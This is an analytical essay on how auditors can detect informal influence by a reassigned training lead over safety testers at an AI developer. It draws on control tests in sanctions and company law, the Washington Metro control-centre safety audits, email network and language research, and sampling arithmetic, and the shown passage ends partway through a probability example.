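*Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023) began with claims worth US$850 million by two state-owned Russian banks. The defendants argued that one of the banks, though not on the sanctions list, was controlled by people who were, including Vladimir Putin (Fountain Court Chambers). The Court of Appeal saw no limit on how a person might achieve control (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *Sanctions*). WilmerHale's *Court Judgment Regarding Scope of the Ownership and Control Test* (2023) quotes the consequence: "Mr Putin could be deemed to control everything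 in Russia." But the court's remarks on control were not binding, because it had already decided the appeal on other grounds (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2023).

The High Court took a narrower view the following month, in *Litasco v Der Mond* (2023). Litasco, a trading company owned by the Russian oil producer Lukoil, was suing over unpaid oil, and the defendants argued that Putin controlled it. Mr Justice Foxton held that the regulation concerns influence a person already has over a company's affairs, not influence he could acquire. Putin might well have been able to take control of Litasco, but there was no evidence that he had. Government guidance issued after *Mints*, which Comsure quotes, likewise rejects the idea that Putin controls every Russian entity "merely by virtue of his occupation of the Russian Presidency". Under the guidance, a finding that he controls a private entity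 needs sufficient evidence in each case.

*Litasco* suggests distinguishing power that someone holds but hasn't used from power she would first have to acquire. The tests then compare roughly as follows.

| Test | Power in use | Power held but unused | Power that the person could acquire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow director | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| De facto director | Counts | Generally does not count | Does not count |
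| IFRS 10 | Counts | Counts | Generally does not count |
| Regulation 7(4), as read in *Mints* | Counts | Counts | Seems to count |
| Regulation 7(4), as read in *Litasco* | Counts | Probably counts | Does not count |

The broad reading in *Mints* fits the words "if he chose to" quite well, but it would be nearly useless in an audit of an AI developer. The chief executive could probably take over any team by sending an email, so she would count as controlling every test, and readers would learn nothing from a finding that applied to every company. An auditor who counted only power in use would have to wait for the training lead to interfere before finding control, even if the lead could edit the test settings at any time. It makes more sense to count the powers the lead holds now, especially those the company could easily remove.

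### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers call a precise requirement a *rule* and a broad one a *standard*. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving dangerously is a standard. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, but a court or official works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, and people who want to obey a standard must predict how someone else will judge their conduct.

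Kaplow argues that a rule is worth the effort of writing when the same conduct happens often and in much the same form. System permissions meet this test because everyone who changes jobs has accounts to close, and an auditor can check a thousand accounts against one rule. Conversations between a training lead and her testers vary much more, so a list of forbidden remarks would be long and would still miss some.

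Rules are also fairer to the people under audit, who can know in advance whether they comply. Lord Hope objected to the "real influence" test in *Holland* largely on this ground. But a rule that is easy to check can also be easy to satisfy without serving its purpose. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan (1991) studied what McBarnet calls *creative compliance*, using the letter of the law to defeat its purpose without breaking it, in group accounts among other areas. British law had defined a subsidiary mainly by share ownership and control over who sat on its board, so companies kept debts in vehicles designed to fall just outside the definition. In 1989, Parliament added a test of dominant influence, which at first applied only where the parent actually exercised that influence. The present law also counts the power to exercise it.

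That history is good evidence against relying on precise rules alone, but people can plan around standards too. Macfarlanes advises companies that want to avoid having de facto directors to give people at the holding company only a right to approve or veto decisions, and to choose job titles carefully. Much of the advice is to run the company properly. Yet a parent that followed it could keep a veto over every important decision while its own directors avoided liability.

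A standard also gives the auditor discretion. One auditor might see a weekly meeting with the training lead as direction and another might see it as sensible cooperation, and the company may not learn which until the report arrives. An auditor could also call everything advice to please the company, or call everything control out of hostility. Before she sees the evidence, the auditor should therefore state how she will apply the standard.

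### Rewriting the criterion

The original criterion was "The training lead holds no position of authority over the safety testers." A better version would be structured like a disqualification order. It would start with a *bright line* (a rule whose breach is clear from records of posts and permissions) and add a functional test for influence that those records don't show.

The bright-line rule sets three conditions that apply while the training lead is leading the model's training. First, she holds no post with authority over the safety tests, and does not approve or veto test plans, pass marks or results. Second, she takes no part in the testers' pay, reviews or promotion, and does not decide how much computing time they get. Third, she cannot change test settings, or see results before the head of testing does. Someone other than the training lead and the head of testing must approve any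 exception in advance, in writing and with an end date. The functional test is met if, during the period under audit, the head of testing and the testers were not accustomed to act on the training lead's directions, given personally or through someone else, about what to test, how hard to test it, what counts as a pass or what to report.

Company law can supply most of the guidance the functional test needs. The auditor judges a message by its content and what followed, whatever the sender called it. A pattern in one important area, such as pass marks, is enough to show control. The auditor doesn't need to show control over a majority of the testers, because one who runs the decisive test can matter more than ten others.

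When the training lead explains how the model works, she is not directing the testers, even if they always rely on her explanations. This exception is similar to the one for professional advice, but it needs a tighter limit because she has a stake in the outcome. It should end when she makes a choice that belongs to the head of testing.

Company law gives a person the benefit of the doubt when her role is unclear, partly because she can lose money or her career if the finding goes against her. An audit of the company's compliance doesn't impose those penalties, so the auditor need not resolve the doubt in that person's favour. If the evidence is mixed, the auditor can report being unable to establish whether the testers acted independently.

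If the training lead still sits on the testers' promotions panel, the company fails the bright-line rule, and the auditor can show this from the panel's membership list without interviewing anyone. This result may be harsh if she has never mentioned the tests at its meetings. If she has left the panel and lost her permissions, but the testers still drop whatever tests she advises against, the company passes the bright-line rule but fails the functional test. If the head of testing overrules her and the testers follow him, the company passes both parts on that evidence.

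## How auditors find informal influence

The rewritten criterion for the reassigned-lead example includes a functional test of whether the testers were accustomed to act on the training lead's directions. No company keeps a record of that, so an auditor has to infer it from decisions, conversations and access to systems. The company under audit controls most of this evidence. Each audit procedure misses some kinds of influence, so a careful auditor uses several and checks whether the results agree.

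### Decision tracing

*Decision tracing* means taking a decision already made and working back through records and interviews to whoever caused it. An auditor who starts from the training lead instead, and looks for signs of her influence, will always find some, including plenty of harmless contact. In the invented company, a trace could go like this:

1. List the changes that people made to the safety tests during the period, such as tests dropped, pass marks moved or results reworded. The auditor takes this list from the test system's own history, because a list from management may omit the awkward cases.
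2. Choose several decisions in which the training lead had a stake, such as dropping a slow test just before release, and a few routine ones for comparison.
3. For each decision, find the earliest record that treats it as settled. This might be an edited settings file or a cancelled booking for computers.
4. Ask whoever made that record what prompted it, then put the same question to the person they name. Continue until someone says the choice was their own or the trail runs out.
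5. Check each link against something written at the time, because people tidy up their reasons afterwards.
6. Compare the person at the end of the trail with the decision-maker named in the company's records.

Tracing one decision explains only that decision, but the functional test concerns habitual influence, so the auditor needs to trace several, including routine ones. If the routine decisions trace back to the head of testing, but those that affected the release date trace back to the training lead, then the training lead intervenes rarely but on important decisions.

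At Metro, the transit authority in Washington, D.C., for example, hundreds of train operators missed their recertification because of waivers. WTOP's *Metro independent investigation uncovers staff training issues, certification* (2022) reports that investigators traced the waivers, which began in March 2020, to the level of the senior vice president of rail and the chief operating officer. They also found that the operations department alone had decided to issue the waivers and later to renew them. Tracing a decision can thus show who had no part in it, which matters when a rule requires someone independent to approve it.

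Tracing works badly when people anticipate what someone wants. If a tester never proposes the slow test because he knows the training lead would object, nobody has made a decision that the auditor can trace. The auditor can partly make up for this by comparing the test plan with the plans for earlier models and asking about anything missing. Tracing is also difficult when conversations weren't recorded, because the auditor has only people's memories to rely on.

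### Confidential interviews

Auditors should usually interview junior staff before their managers. Junior staff know whose instructions they follow, and they can describe specific events for the auditor to raise with the managers. If the managers were interviewed first, they would learn what the auditor was interested in and could brief their staff.

The auditor chooses interviewees from a complete staff list and ideally sees most of the team, so that managers can't easily work out who said what. The interviews take place away from the office, with no manager or company lawyer in the room. Before starting, the auditor explains who will see the notes and promises no more secrecy than the law allows. She then asks about a recent event, goes through it in order, and asks whether any message or file would confirm the account. She interviews the testers first, then the head of testing, and finally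 the training lead, who should have a chance to respond to what the others said.

Asking "Who is your manager?" will usually get the organisation chart back. "Does the training lead still direct your work?" is little better, because it asks the tester to reach the auditor's conclusion for her. A tester who thinks of the training lead's messages as advice could honestly answer no, even if he has followed every one of them. Questions about events avoid this problem:

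- What was the last test that you planned but didn't run? Who told you to stop the test, and how?
- When you last saw a worrying result, whom did you tell first? What did you do after they replied?
- How did you find out that the pass mark had changed? Who had talked about changing it before then?
- When did the head of testing and the training lead last want different things from you? Whose work did you do first?
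- When did you last wait for someone's agreement before doing something that the procedures let you decide?
- Has anyone talked to you about this interview?

Interviews can uncover conversations that left no record, but witnesses forget things, fear for their jobs and sometimes hold grudges. In a team of five, confidentiality is hard to protect because a single detail in the report could identify its source. Removing the detail protects the witness but makes the claim harder for the company to answer. One person's account is usually a lead that needs following up before it can count as a finding.

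An auditor can strengthen evidence of informal influence by comparing separate accounts of the same decision. She picks an event that several people witnessed, asks each of them the same open questions before they can confer, and notes where they disagree about who spoke, when, and what happened next. Small differences are normal. If several people use the same unusual phrase, someone may have coached them, and the auditor should ask where they heard it. If all the junior staff agree with one another but disagree with their manager, she should look for a record or an object that settles the point. People interviewed separately can still share a mistake, especially if a rumour has gone round the office.

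### Access, rewards and meetings

Some sources of influence are easier to check than conversations. The auditor can watch an administrator export the live list of system permissions, then compare it with the date the training lead changed roles. Access logs show whether she used any permissions she kept. The personnel system should show who wrote or edited each tester's performance review, and the auditor can ask who attended the meeting that settled bonuses. For budgets, the auditor finds out who granted or refused each of the testers' last ten or so requests for staff and computing time.

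These checks give firm evidence of the powers someone holds, which suits the bright-line part of the criterion. They give less evidence of whether she uses those powers, and they miss a training lead who phones the reviewer before he writes the review. When several people share an account, the log also doesn't show which of them used it.

Watching meetings can show how a team treats formal powers in practice. The auditor needs to attend several ordinary meetings, including at least one with a real decision on the agenda. She notes who speaks just before the group settles on an answer, whose objection ends a discussion, and whether anyone suggests checking with a person who isn't there, and later compares her notes with the minutes. A well-run meeting is weak evidence of independence, because people behave better when an auditor is watching and may have settled everything beforehand. Problems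 she does see are more informative, since the team had a reason to hide them.

Unannounced visits leave less time for preparation. The auditor needs a right of entry, from a law or a contract, and should arrive with a short list of things to look at, such as who is sitting with the testers and what is on the test schedule. A single visit may fall on a dull morning, and a warning can cross an office in seconds. Where most work happens on screens, an unannounced request for a permissions list may be more useful than an unannounced visitor. (Whether AI companies would give auditors such access is a separate problem.)

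All of these procedures depend on the auditor knowing roughly where to look. A protected reporting channel lets staff point out problems the auditor hadn't thought to look for. It should send reports to someone outside the chain of command, accept anonymous reports, and allow follow-up questions. The organisation also has to forbid retaliation and record what it did about each report, so that an auditor can check a sample. Few reports could mean that little is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel, and the auditor has to ask staff to find out which.

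### The Washington Metro control centre

The Washington Metro's Rail Operations Control Center directed trains, switched track power on and off, and coordinated emergency responses. Its *controllers* gave instructions by radio from consoles. An independent regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, oversees the railway. According to DCist, the commission was created in response to a 2015 smoke accident that killed one person and sent 84 others to hospital.

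The commission began auditing the control centre in January 2020 and published some early findings in May. In late June, Metro reassigned the centre's director, who had worked there for nearly 20 years. DCist reported that he would oversee two of Metro's lines instead. If he was the only problem, his departure might have solved it.

For the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Safety Audit of the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (September 2020), auditors interviewed 28 people, including the director and 21 of the 26 controllers employed in March. They met the controllers off-site, covered every shift and took measures to let them speak freely. They also watched the control room, listened to radio traffic and recordings from microphones in the room, and examined schedules and access logs. Quotations in the report generally reflected what several people had said or matched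 other evidence.

The auditors concluded from their interviews and observations that the centre's most senior leaders had regularly told controllers to ignore procedures and checklists. They learned of several incidents in which managers, including the director and the senior vice president of rail services, broke safety procedures or told controllers to break them. In one example from Greater Greater Washington's account of the May findings, the director had a controller send a train past a red signal without confirming that the track switches were secure. During a fire in December 2019, managers also removed from duty a controller who was using the checklists properly, which would have shown the others what to expect if they did the same. The director gave his instructions while he was in the post, and these reports contain no mention of him directing controllers after he left.

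Metro had a conference line to keep senior managers informed during disruptions. The recordings showed that managers outside the control room regularly used it to give instructions as events unfolded. An auditor reviewing only documents would probably have missed this, because the line's stated purpose was to share information. The commission accepted that senior leaders may sometimes need to direct operations, but thought their interruptions and conflicting instructions were making emergencies harder to handle.

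Hearing separate accounts also helped the auditors find informal influence. Almost all the controllers said that managers routinely changed settings on the controllers' consoles remotely, without coordinating with them. In one case, a marker showing a work zone vanished from a controller's screen while crews were still on the tracks. The director told the auditors that he was unaware of any such changes, and that if managers did make them, controllers "can see what they did not do". After the May findings, Metro told managers to stop. Its own quality department then found nine more instances in the second half of May, which confirmed that the changes happened, as the controllers had said. The department found none in June, but the director was still in his post for most of that month, so the improvement should not be credited to his departure.

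A Metro spokesperson told Greater Greater Washington that the signalling system stopped anyone in the centre from setting conflicting routes for trains. If so, the practice was less dangerous for trains than it sounds, but this safeguard wouldn't help a controller who had lost track of a work crew.

The most serious claim about interference concerns the weeks after the director left, when the commission had sent Metro a draft of the audit to check. According to the final report, the senior vice president then told controllers not to talk to the commission, to resist the changes it required, and to "paint a rosy picture" of the centre for an internal review team. At least some of these conversations took place away from the microphones. The report doesn't explain how the auditors learned of them. The auditors' interviews ran through July, and Metro's comments on the draft are dated 28 August,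 so they probably learned of the conversations outside the main round of interviews. If the claim is true, the pressure on controllers came from someone senior to the director, and checking that the director had left would not have detected it.

### What Metro answered

In its comments on the draft, Metro (WMATA, 2020) accepted much of the criticism and acknowledged that many of the centre's failings were symptoms of its culture. But it objected that the claims about threats and harassment rested on months-old statements from unnamed employees, without details it could act on. It asked the commission to share such details in confidence and pointed out that its own observers could not take part in the commission's investigations.

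The objection has some merit, because an employer can't discipline a manager for threats if nobody says who made them or when. But those details could have identified the controllers to the organisation they feared. The commission did give Metro's inspector general the name of one lower-level manager who controllers said might have been drunk at work. The inspector general found no credible evidence of this.

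Metro also had ways for staff to report problems, including a safety hotline and a confidential system run partly by an outside party. But controllers told the auditors that they no longer saw any point in reporting faults, because trains had been losing their speed signals at the same places for years and nobody had fixed the problem.

After the audit came out, Metro moved the senior vice president to an advisory role and hired a law firm, Littler Mendelson, to investigate. WTOP's *Law firm hired by Metro says no evidence managers fostered ‘toxic workplace culture’* (2020) reports that the firm spent three months investigating and interviewed 12 randomly selected employees. The firm found no evidence to support the claims of interference, although it found that disrespectful conduct was commonplace. Metro's general manager said in WMATA's *Metro releases independent investigation into ROCC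 claims by oversight body* (2020) that the firm's report "exonerates" the senior vice president and the former director, but the commission stood by its audit.

"Exonerates" is too strong, because the firm never questioned the original witnesses. It had asked the commission's lawyers for access to the controllers behind the claims but received no reply. It also worked for the employer, so a frightened controller would have had less reason to trust it than to trust the regulator. But the commission published no evidence that would let a reader check the claim about the senior vice president, and she was entitled to an accusation she could answer. The claim that managers told controllers to ignore procedures is much better supported, because it rests on many interviews and the auditors' own observations. It remains unresolved whether the senior vice president told staff not to talk to the auditors.

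### The 2025 audit

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Safety Audit of the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (2025) included 69 interviews across the control centre, rail operations and training. Four of the 11 controllers interviewed described what might have been someone changing their consoles without their knowledge. The commission had closed its earlier finding on this problem in March 2021, after six months of reports that showed compliance.

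Besides taking the four controllers' accounts, the auditors asked Metro for a year of console data, which showed four instances. One was a test on a closed section of track, and Metro linked another to the worldwide CrowdStrike computer outage of July 2024. Metro could not explain the other two because the manager on duty had since left. The report doesn't match the four instances to what the controllers described, so the data support their general claim but not necessarily each account. Four instances in a year is also far fewer than nine in about two weeks.

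Metro objected that the auditors should have told it immediately, and wanted the finding removed unless they supplied supporting data. But one of the control centre's own managers had already given the auditors the data. Metro had not known about the four instances until the auditors raised them, so the commission concluded that the monitoring Metro had set up after 2020 was no longer working. The records already existed, but no one looked at them until a conversation with controllers prompted it.

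Some findings were more encouraging. Every desk had a working microphone. Interview answers also differed enough that the auditors inferred managers were no longer coaching staff beforehand. This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence, since a manager can discourage people from raising a subject without giving them lines to repeat.

Metro had more trouble with the rule against switching track power back on too early. In early 2021, staff kept bypassing the interim safeguards even after Metro revised the process and retrained them. The commission refused to accept that the problem was solved. By 2025, a separate power desk was handling power restoration as intended. Giving the decision to different people seems to have worked better than repeating the instruction, though Metro changed several things at once.

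A group chat on Microsoft Teams replaced the conference line. Staff told the auditors that managers used the chat to give the control centre feedback on operations. The auditors asked for a year of messages, but Metro refused because, it said, the whole organisation used the channel. Without the messages, the auditors couldn't distinguish information from instructions, as they had in 2020 using recordings of the conference line.

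### Making contact visible in advance

Metro's auditors had to reconstruct contact after it happened. Some legal regimes instead require organisations to record or restrict contact from the start, because the authorities expect a particular person or company to try to exert influence.

One example is the US rules on *foreign ownership, control or influence*. A company needs a security clearance to work on classified contracts, and a foreign owner could use its position to obtain secrets or disrupt the work. The National Industrial Security Program rules therefore require a foreign-owned company doing this work to agree with the government on measures that limit the owner's influence. Under a *special security agreement*, the owner can keep a representative on the board, but the board must also include approved American directors with no other ties to the company or its owner. A committee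 of cleared directors and managers oversees security.

These agreements cover everyday contact as well as board seats. Typically, a security officer or one of the outside directors approves visits between the company and its parent in advance, and the company keeps a file of requests, approvals and contact reports. An electronic communications plan sets out how the company will separate its telephones, email and networks from its parent's and monitor the traffic between them. Each year, the company reports on its compliance and any breaches, and the responsible government agency meets the security committee to review the arrangement.

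The main advantage for an auditor is that an unrecorded contact can itself be a breach. She can compare the log with calendars and telephone records, and she doesn't have to prove that a missing call contained an instruction. The AI developer in the invented case could keep a similar log of the training lead's contact with the testers. If the log covered every technical question, people would stop asking or stop logging, so it should probably cover only conversations about decisions that belong to the head of testing. A dishonest employee could still write "technical discussion" and leave out the rest.

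Little public evidence shows how well the foreign-ownership rules work. In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure sufficient oversight of these contractors, partly because it didn't systematically collect and analyse the information it needed. That criticism is old and concerns the department's oversight more than the logs. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without logging, but the government is unlikely to leave some contractors unprotected for a test.

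Merger control has a closer parallel to the reassigned lead. When a company buys a competitor, a competition authority may order it to *hold* the acquired business *separate* while the authority investigates, or until the company sells the part it has agreed to give up. The owner must stop directing people who know that it owns their employer and who may end up working for it permanently. An independent manager often runs the business in the meantime. A *monitoring trustee*, usually paid by the company but reporting to the authority, checks that the owner doesn't interfere. The trustee may visit sites, interview staff, check who can see confidential information, and review whether the managers' bonuses depend on the owner's results.

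In 2017, the US Federal Trade Commission published a review of its merger remedies from 2006 to 2012. In its case studies, every sale of a complete ongoing business had preserved competition, compared with about 70% of sales of selected assets. This is good evidence about what companies should sell but little evidence about trustees, because a remedy can succeed for reasons unrelated to monitoring, such as a capable buyer.

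Enforcement gives a better idea of what the monitoring adds. After Facebook bought Giphy, a library of animated images, the UK's competition authority ordered it to keep the businesses separate and report regularly on its compliance. In 2021 the authority fined Facebook £50.5 million, almost all of it for deliberately leaving required information out of those reports. The authority could penalize these omissions without showing that Facebook had given Giphy's staff any instructions.

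## What message records and samples can prove

A company that keeps no log of the training lead's contact with the testers will still have most of their email and chat messages. These show who wrote to whom, when and often why. Researchers have tried for about twenty years to work out from such records who holds power in an organisation, and their results suggest that an auditor should use messages mainly to decide where to look.

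### Who writes to whom

Researchers treat a group's messages as a network, in which a line joins any two people who have written to each other. A person's *degree* is the number of people she is joined to. Her *betweenness* is the number of pairs of other people for whom the shortest route through the network runs through her. (If a pair has several equally short routes, each counts as a fraction.)

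Suppose the training lead in the invented company exchanges messages with the head of testing and two testers, Ana and Ben. Ana and Ben also write to each other. A third tester, Cho, writes only to the head of testing.

| Person | Exchanges messages with | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lead | Head of testing, Ana, Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Head of testing | Training lead, Cho | 2 | 3 |
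| Ana | Training lead, Ben | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | Training lead, Ana | 2 | 0 |
| Cho | Head of testing | 1 | 0 |

The other four people form six pairs. The training lead connects four of those pairs, because Ana and Ben can reach the head of testing and Cho only through her. The head of testing has the same degree as Ana but higher betweenness, because the others can reach Cho only through him.

The training lead is the most central person on both measures. But the figures would be the same if she only answered technical questions, or if an assistant who booked the computers had her place in the network.

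A well-known study of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had a similar result. The federal energy regulator had published a large collection of Enron staff emails, which became the standard data for this research. *Automated Social Hierarchy Detection through Email Network Analysis* (Rowe, Creamer and colleagues, 2007) ranked 54 people in Enron's western power-trading unit. It scored them from 0 to 100 by combining eleven measures, including degree, betweenness and how quickly people got replies. The head of the unit came first, followed by two administrative assistants. Two vice presidents ranked 17th and 24th.

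Rowe and colleagues counted the assistants' high rankings as a success, since both worked for the head of the unit. An auditor who took the ranking as a list of decision-makers would have accused the wrong people. The study gives no overall accuracy figure. Its software also lets a user who thinks the chart is wrong change the weights to emphasise "the correct individuals", so an auditor could produce whatever answer she expected. *Discovering Organizational Hierarchy through a Corporate Ranking Algorithm*, by Creamer, Stolfo and colleagues, describes a later version of the method that calculates the weights from the data by a standard statistical technique, which leaves less room for this.

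*Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022), a much larger study, compared a month of email counts for 241,718 Microsoft employees with the true reporting lines. Senior people were more central on average. But neither of two published methods for reconstructing who reported to whom did consistently better than a crude baseline that joined people through their *weakest* email ties. Joining them through their strongest ties worked best. An average across thousands of employees is therefore a poor guide to one person's role.

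In the Microsoft data, on average about 9% of pairs within a team exchanged an email that month, compared with 0.2% of pairs from different teams. If testers in a separate team often write to the training lead, the auditor therefore has good reason to ask why, although a thorough handover would produce the same messages.

Josephs and colleagues also warn against relying on the public Enron emails, because they come from 158 people, mostly in upper management, at a company that was collapsing. Researchers still use the emails as a benchmark, and *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (2026) treats them as representative of ordinary workplace email.

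An auditor might learn more from a change in the pattern than from the pattern itself. If the testers kept writing to the training lead just as often after the memo, the auditor would want to know why. But software that looks for changes will also find harmless ones. *A generalized Bayesian method for identifying local and global changepoints* (2026) describes a search for changes in 100 weeks of Enron email. One change it detected was an employee switching email addresses. The 100 accounts in the data belonged to only 89 people, so the researchers had to match accounts to people before they could trust the results.

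### What people write

The words in a message can also indicate rank. For *Phrases that signal workplace hierarchy* (2012), Eric Gilbert compared the emails that Enron staff sent to superiors with those they sent to equals and subordinates. "Thought you would" strongly suggested that the recipient outranked the sender, and "let's discuss" suggested that the recipient did not. According to Georgia Tech's *Email Language Tips Off Work Hierarchy* (2012), even the word "weekend" was a sign that the sender was writing to a superior.

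The auditor rarely needs to find out who outranks whom, because the company's records already show it. The training lead is presumably senior to the testers, so they may write to her respectfully whether or not she directs their tests.

Prabhakaran, Rambow and Diab (2012), in *Who's (Really) the Boss?*, asked a question closer to the auditor's, namely who had the power to direct or approve someone else's actions within a single email conversation, regardless of their place on the organisation chart. An annotator read 122 Enron conversations and named the people who seemed to have this power. The researchers then compared her answers with a reconstruction of Enron's hierarchy that Agarwal and colleagues had published the same year. It covered 1,518 employees and 13,724 pairs in which one person outranked the other.

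Rank and perceived power hardly overlapped. Of the 113 participants who outranked someone else in their conversation, the annotator thought only 12 had power in it. She saw power in 107 participants in total, and 95 of them outranked nobody in their conversation. This may be partly because most participants only received messages, and a boss who is merely copied in has little chance to look powerful. Still, the result supports checking who directs a task separately from who is senior.

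Readers also disagreed about who had power. When two more annotators read 47 of the conversations, one identified 19 people with power and the other 13, and they agreed on only eight. In one conversation, a man asked a colleague to review something "if you have any time", and the colleague promptly passed the job to someone else. The first annotator read this as a superior assigning work, but the other two thought it could be a request from an equal. Software that Prabhakaran and colleagues trained to copy the first annotator found 70% of the people she had named. But about 41% of the people it picked out were not on her list, even though it used labels that people had added by hand.

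Another line of research looks at small words people choose without thinking, such as articles and prepositions. People in conversation tend to echo each other's use of these words. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people with less power do this more. Suppose 60% of a tester's replies to the training lead contain an article, but 66% do when her message contained one. His *coordination* towards her on articles is then six percentage points.

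The researchers measured coordination in about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 between lawyers and judges at the US Supreme Court. Software using these measurements identified the higher-status person in 57.7% of the Wikipedia pairs and 70.4% of the court pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained it on one setting and tested it on the other, accuracy was 55% to 57%. Software that counted all words was right about 99.5% of the court pairs, helped by phrases such as "Your honor", but did worse than guessing when tested across settings. Word lists from Enron may fail at an AI company for the same reason.

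How much people echo each other is too uncertain a sign of authority to use as evidence against anyone. One study found that after Wikipedia editors became administrators, they echoed other people less and other people echoed them more, with the largest change in the second month. In the reassigned-lead example, an auditor might hope to see the reverse after someone loses authority. But the study followed people who gained status, and *Not that much power* (Xu, Cole and Reitter, 2018) later found that the effect disappeared or reversed after accounting for simpler features, such as the length of what people said.

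Today an auditor would be more likely to give the messages to a large language model and ask who is in charge. The model can take account of meaning, so it might spot an order phrased as a suggestion. Recent studies give some reason to expect this, but they do not measure how accurately a model can identify who directs whom in real workplace messages. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) assigned six models high-status or low-status roles, such as school principal and teacher. The models' conversations reproduced key effects of power, though unevenly, but acting out a role is a different task from identifying who holds power in other people's messages.

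Models may also infer connections too readily. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scenario that could come from an audit. The day before a meeting about your promotion, you notice an increase in emails between your boss and a colleague, and then you don't get the promotion. The model has to rate how likely it is that the colleague had something to do with it. The increase in emails alone can't establish that, but according to the paper's title, perceiving illusory patterns leads models to make spurious inferences.

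Language models are also changing the messages themselves. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared over 600 emails and found that models wrote in a mostly formal and empathetic style, while people's emails varied more. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic. If the testers and the training lead all use models to write or rewrite their messages, those messages will probably contain fewer clues to who defers to whom.

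An auditor can sensibly use a language model to search a large collection for messages that might contain a direction, and have it quote each one so that she can read it in context. She should also read a random sample of the messages it did not flag, to see what it misses.

### What the messages leave out

Messages contain only what people chose to write down. If the training lead instructs a tester over lunch or on a private phone, the company's email may show only that the tester changed his mind. People who know that an auditor will read their messages have an extra reason to talk elsewhere. A sudden drop in messages could therefore mean that her influence has ended or that it continues outside the company's records.

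Even a large archive can be missing messages. Rowe and colleagues mention signs that many Enron emails had disappeared, either through deletion or when someone converted the files. Staff later had some of their messages removed from the public collection, according to *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026). Removing them was reasonable for a public archive, but an auditor needs to know who could delete messages and whether anyone did.

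The law may also limit what an auditor can read. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights decided that a worker had a right to privacy in messages he sent from an account he had set up for work. Under that judgment, courts should consider whether the employer warned its staff, how much it read, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. Rules differ between countries, so an auditor needs legal advice before reading anyone's messages. She can reduce the intrusion by starting with a few traced decisions and reading only the messages around them.

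Even a complete message archive would not settle whether a central person is an adviser or a boss. In the five-person network, Ana and Ben might write to the training lead for help every day because the model keeps crashing, even if the lead has no authority over them. Message analysis therefore works best as part of decision tracing.

### How many decisions to check

Tracing takes time, so the auditor usually checks a sample of decisions. Suppose that the training lead steered a share *p* of all decisions about the tests, and that tracing a steered decision reveals her part in it with probability *d*. Each randomly chosen decision then has a *p* × *d* chance of exposing her. In a sample of *n* decisions, the chance of finding at least one steered decision is

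1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If she steered 5% of decisions and every steered decision left a trace, a sample of 59 decisions would have a 95% chance of including at least one that exposed her. If only 30% of steered decisions left a trace, that chance would fall to about 59%, and the auditor would need a sample of 199 to bring it back to 95%.

The formula also shows that a clean sample may prove little. If every steered decision leaves a trace, an auditor who finds none in a sample of 59 decisions can say with 95% confidence that the training lead steered no more than about 5% of all decisions. If only 30% of steered decisions leave a trace, that limit rises to about 17%, or one decision in six.

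A bigger sample doesn't always help, because a steered decision may leave no evidence to find. Suppose the testers made only 40 decisions, the training lead steered two of them, and the auditor traces all 40. If each steered decision has a 30% chance of leaving evidence, she still has a 49% chance of finding neither.

The formula treats traces as independent, which may be too optimistic, because a training lead who prefers the telephone will use it for most decisions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she always writes things down and a 70% chance that she never does. The average chance of a trace is still 30%, but the auditor's chance of catching her from messages cannot exceed 30%, however many decisions the auditor traces. Once the auditor reaches that limit, interviewing another tester would help more than tracing another decision.

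Nobody knows *d* in advance, but the auditor can roughly estimate it by taking some instructions that the head of testing openly says he gave and checking how many she could have found from the records alone. If she could have found three out of ten, 30% is a reasonable starting figure. The true figure is probably lower for influence that someone wants to hide.

Choosing which decisions to trace by their importance can save a lot of work. Suppose the testers made 200 decisions, 40 of which could delay the release, and the training lead steered ten of those 40. If each steered decision has a 30% chance of showing a trace, checking 59 of the 200 at random would expose at least one about 60% of the time, while checking the 40 release decisions would expose at least one 97% of the time. But if the auditor has guessed wrong about what the lead cares about, the 40 she checks may include none of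 the steered ones. She also can't use them to estimate how many of the 200 the lead steered, so a small random sample of the rest is worth adding.

Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If the auditor wrongly sees steering in 2% of innocent decisions, a sample of 59 innocent decisions has about a 70% chance of producing at least one false alarm. One suspicious decision in a large sample is therefore weak evidence, and the functional test is about habitual steering anyway.

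### How far a result should move the auditor

An audit result should change the auditor's opinion only as far as it distinguishes a company that complies from one that does not. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 companies have each reassigned a training lead, and in 200 of them she still directs the testers. Before the audit, the probability that a given company's lead still directs the testers is therefore 20%.

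The auditor first looks at the organisation charts. All 800 compliant companies pass, and so do 190 (95%) of the other 200. The lead still directs the testers in 190 of the 990 companies that pass, or 19.2%. The check lowers the probability by less than one percentage point because nearly every company passes it.

The auditor then conducts interviews and traces decisions at the 990 companies. Suppose the auditor catches 70% of the leads who still direct the testers but wrongly accuses 10% of those who don't.

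- **Clean result:** The auditor misses 57 of the 190 and correctly clears 720 of the 800. Among these 777 companies, the probability is 57 in 777, or 7.3%.
- **Adverse result:** She catches 133 of the 190 but wrongly accuses 80 of the 800. Among these 213 companies, the probability is 133 in 213, or 62%.

An adverse result more than triples the probability that a company is not compliant, but 80 of the 213 accused training leads have done nothing wrong. That many are wrongly accused because the false-alarm rate, though only 10%, applies to the 800 compliant companies, which greatly outnumber the others.

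The starting probability also matters a great deal. With the same tests, it changes the results as follows.

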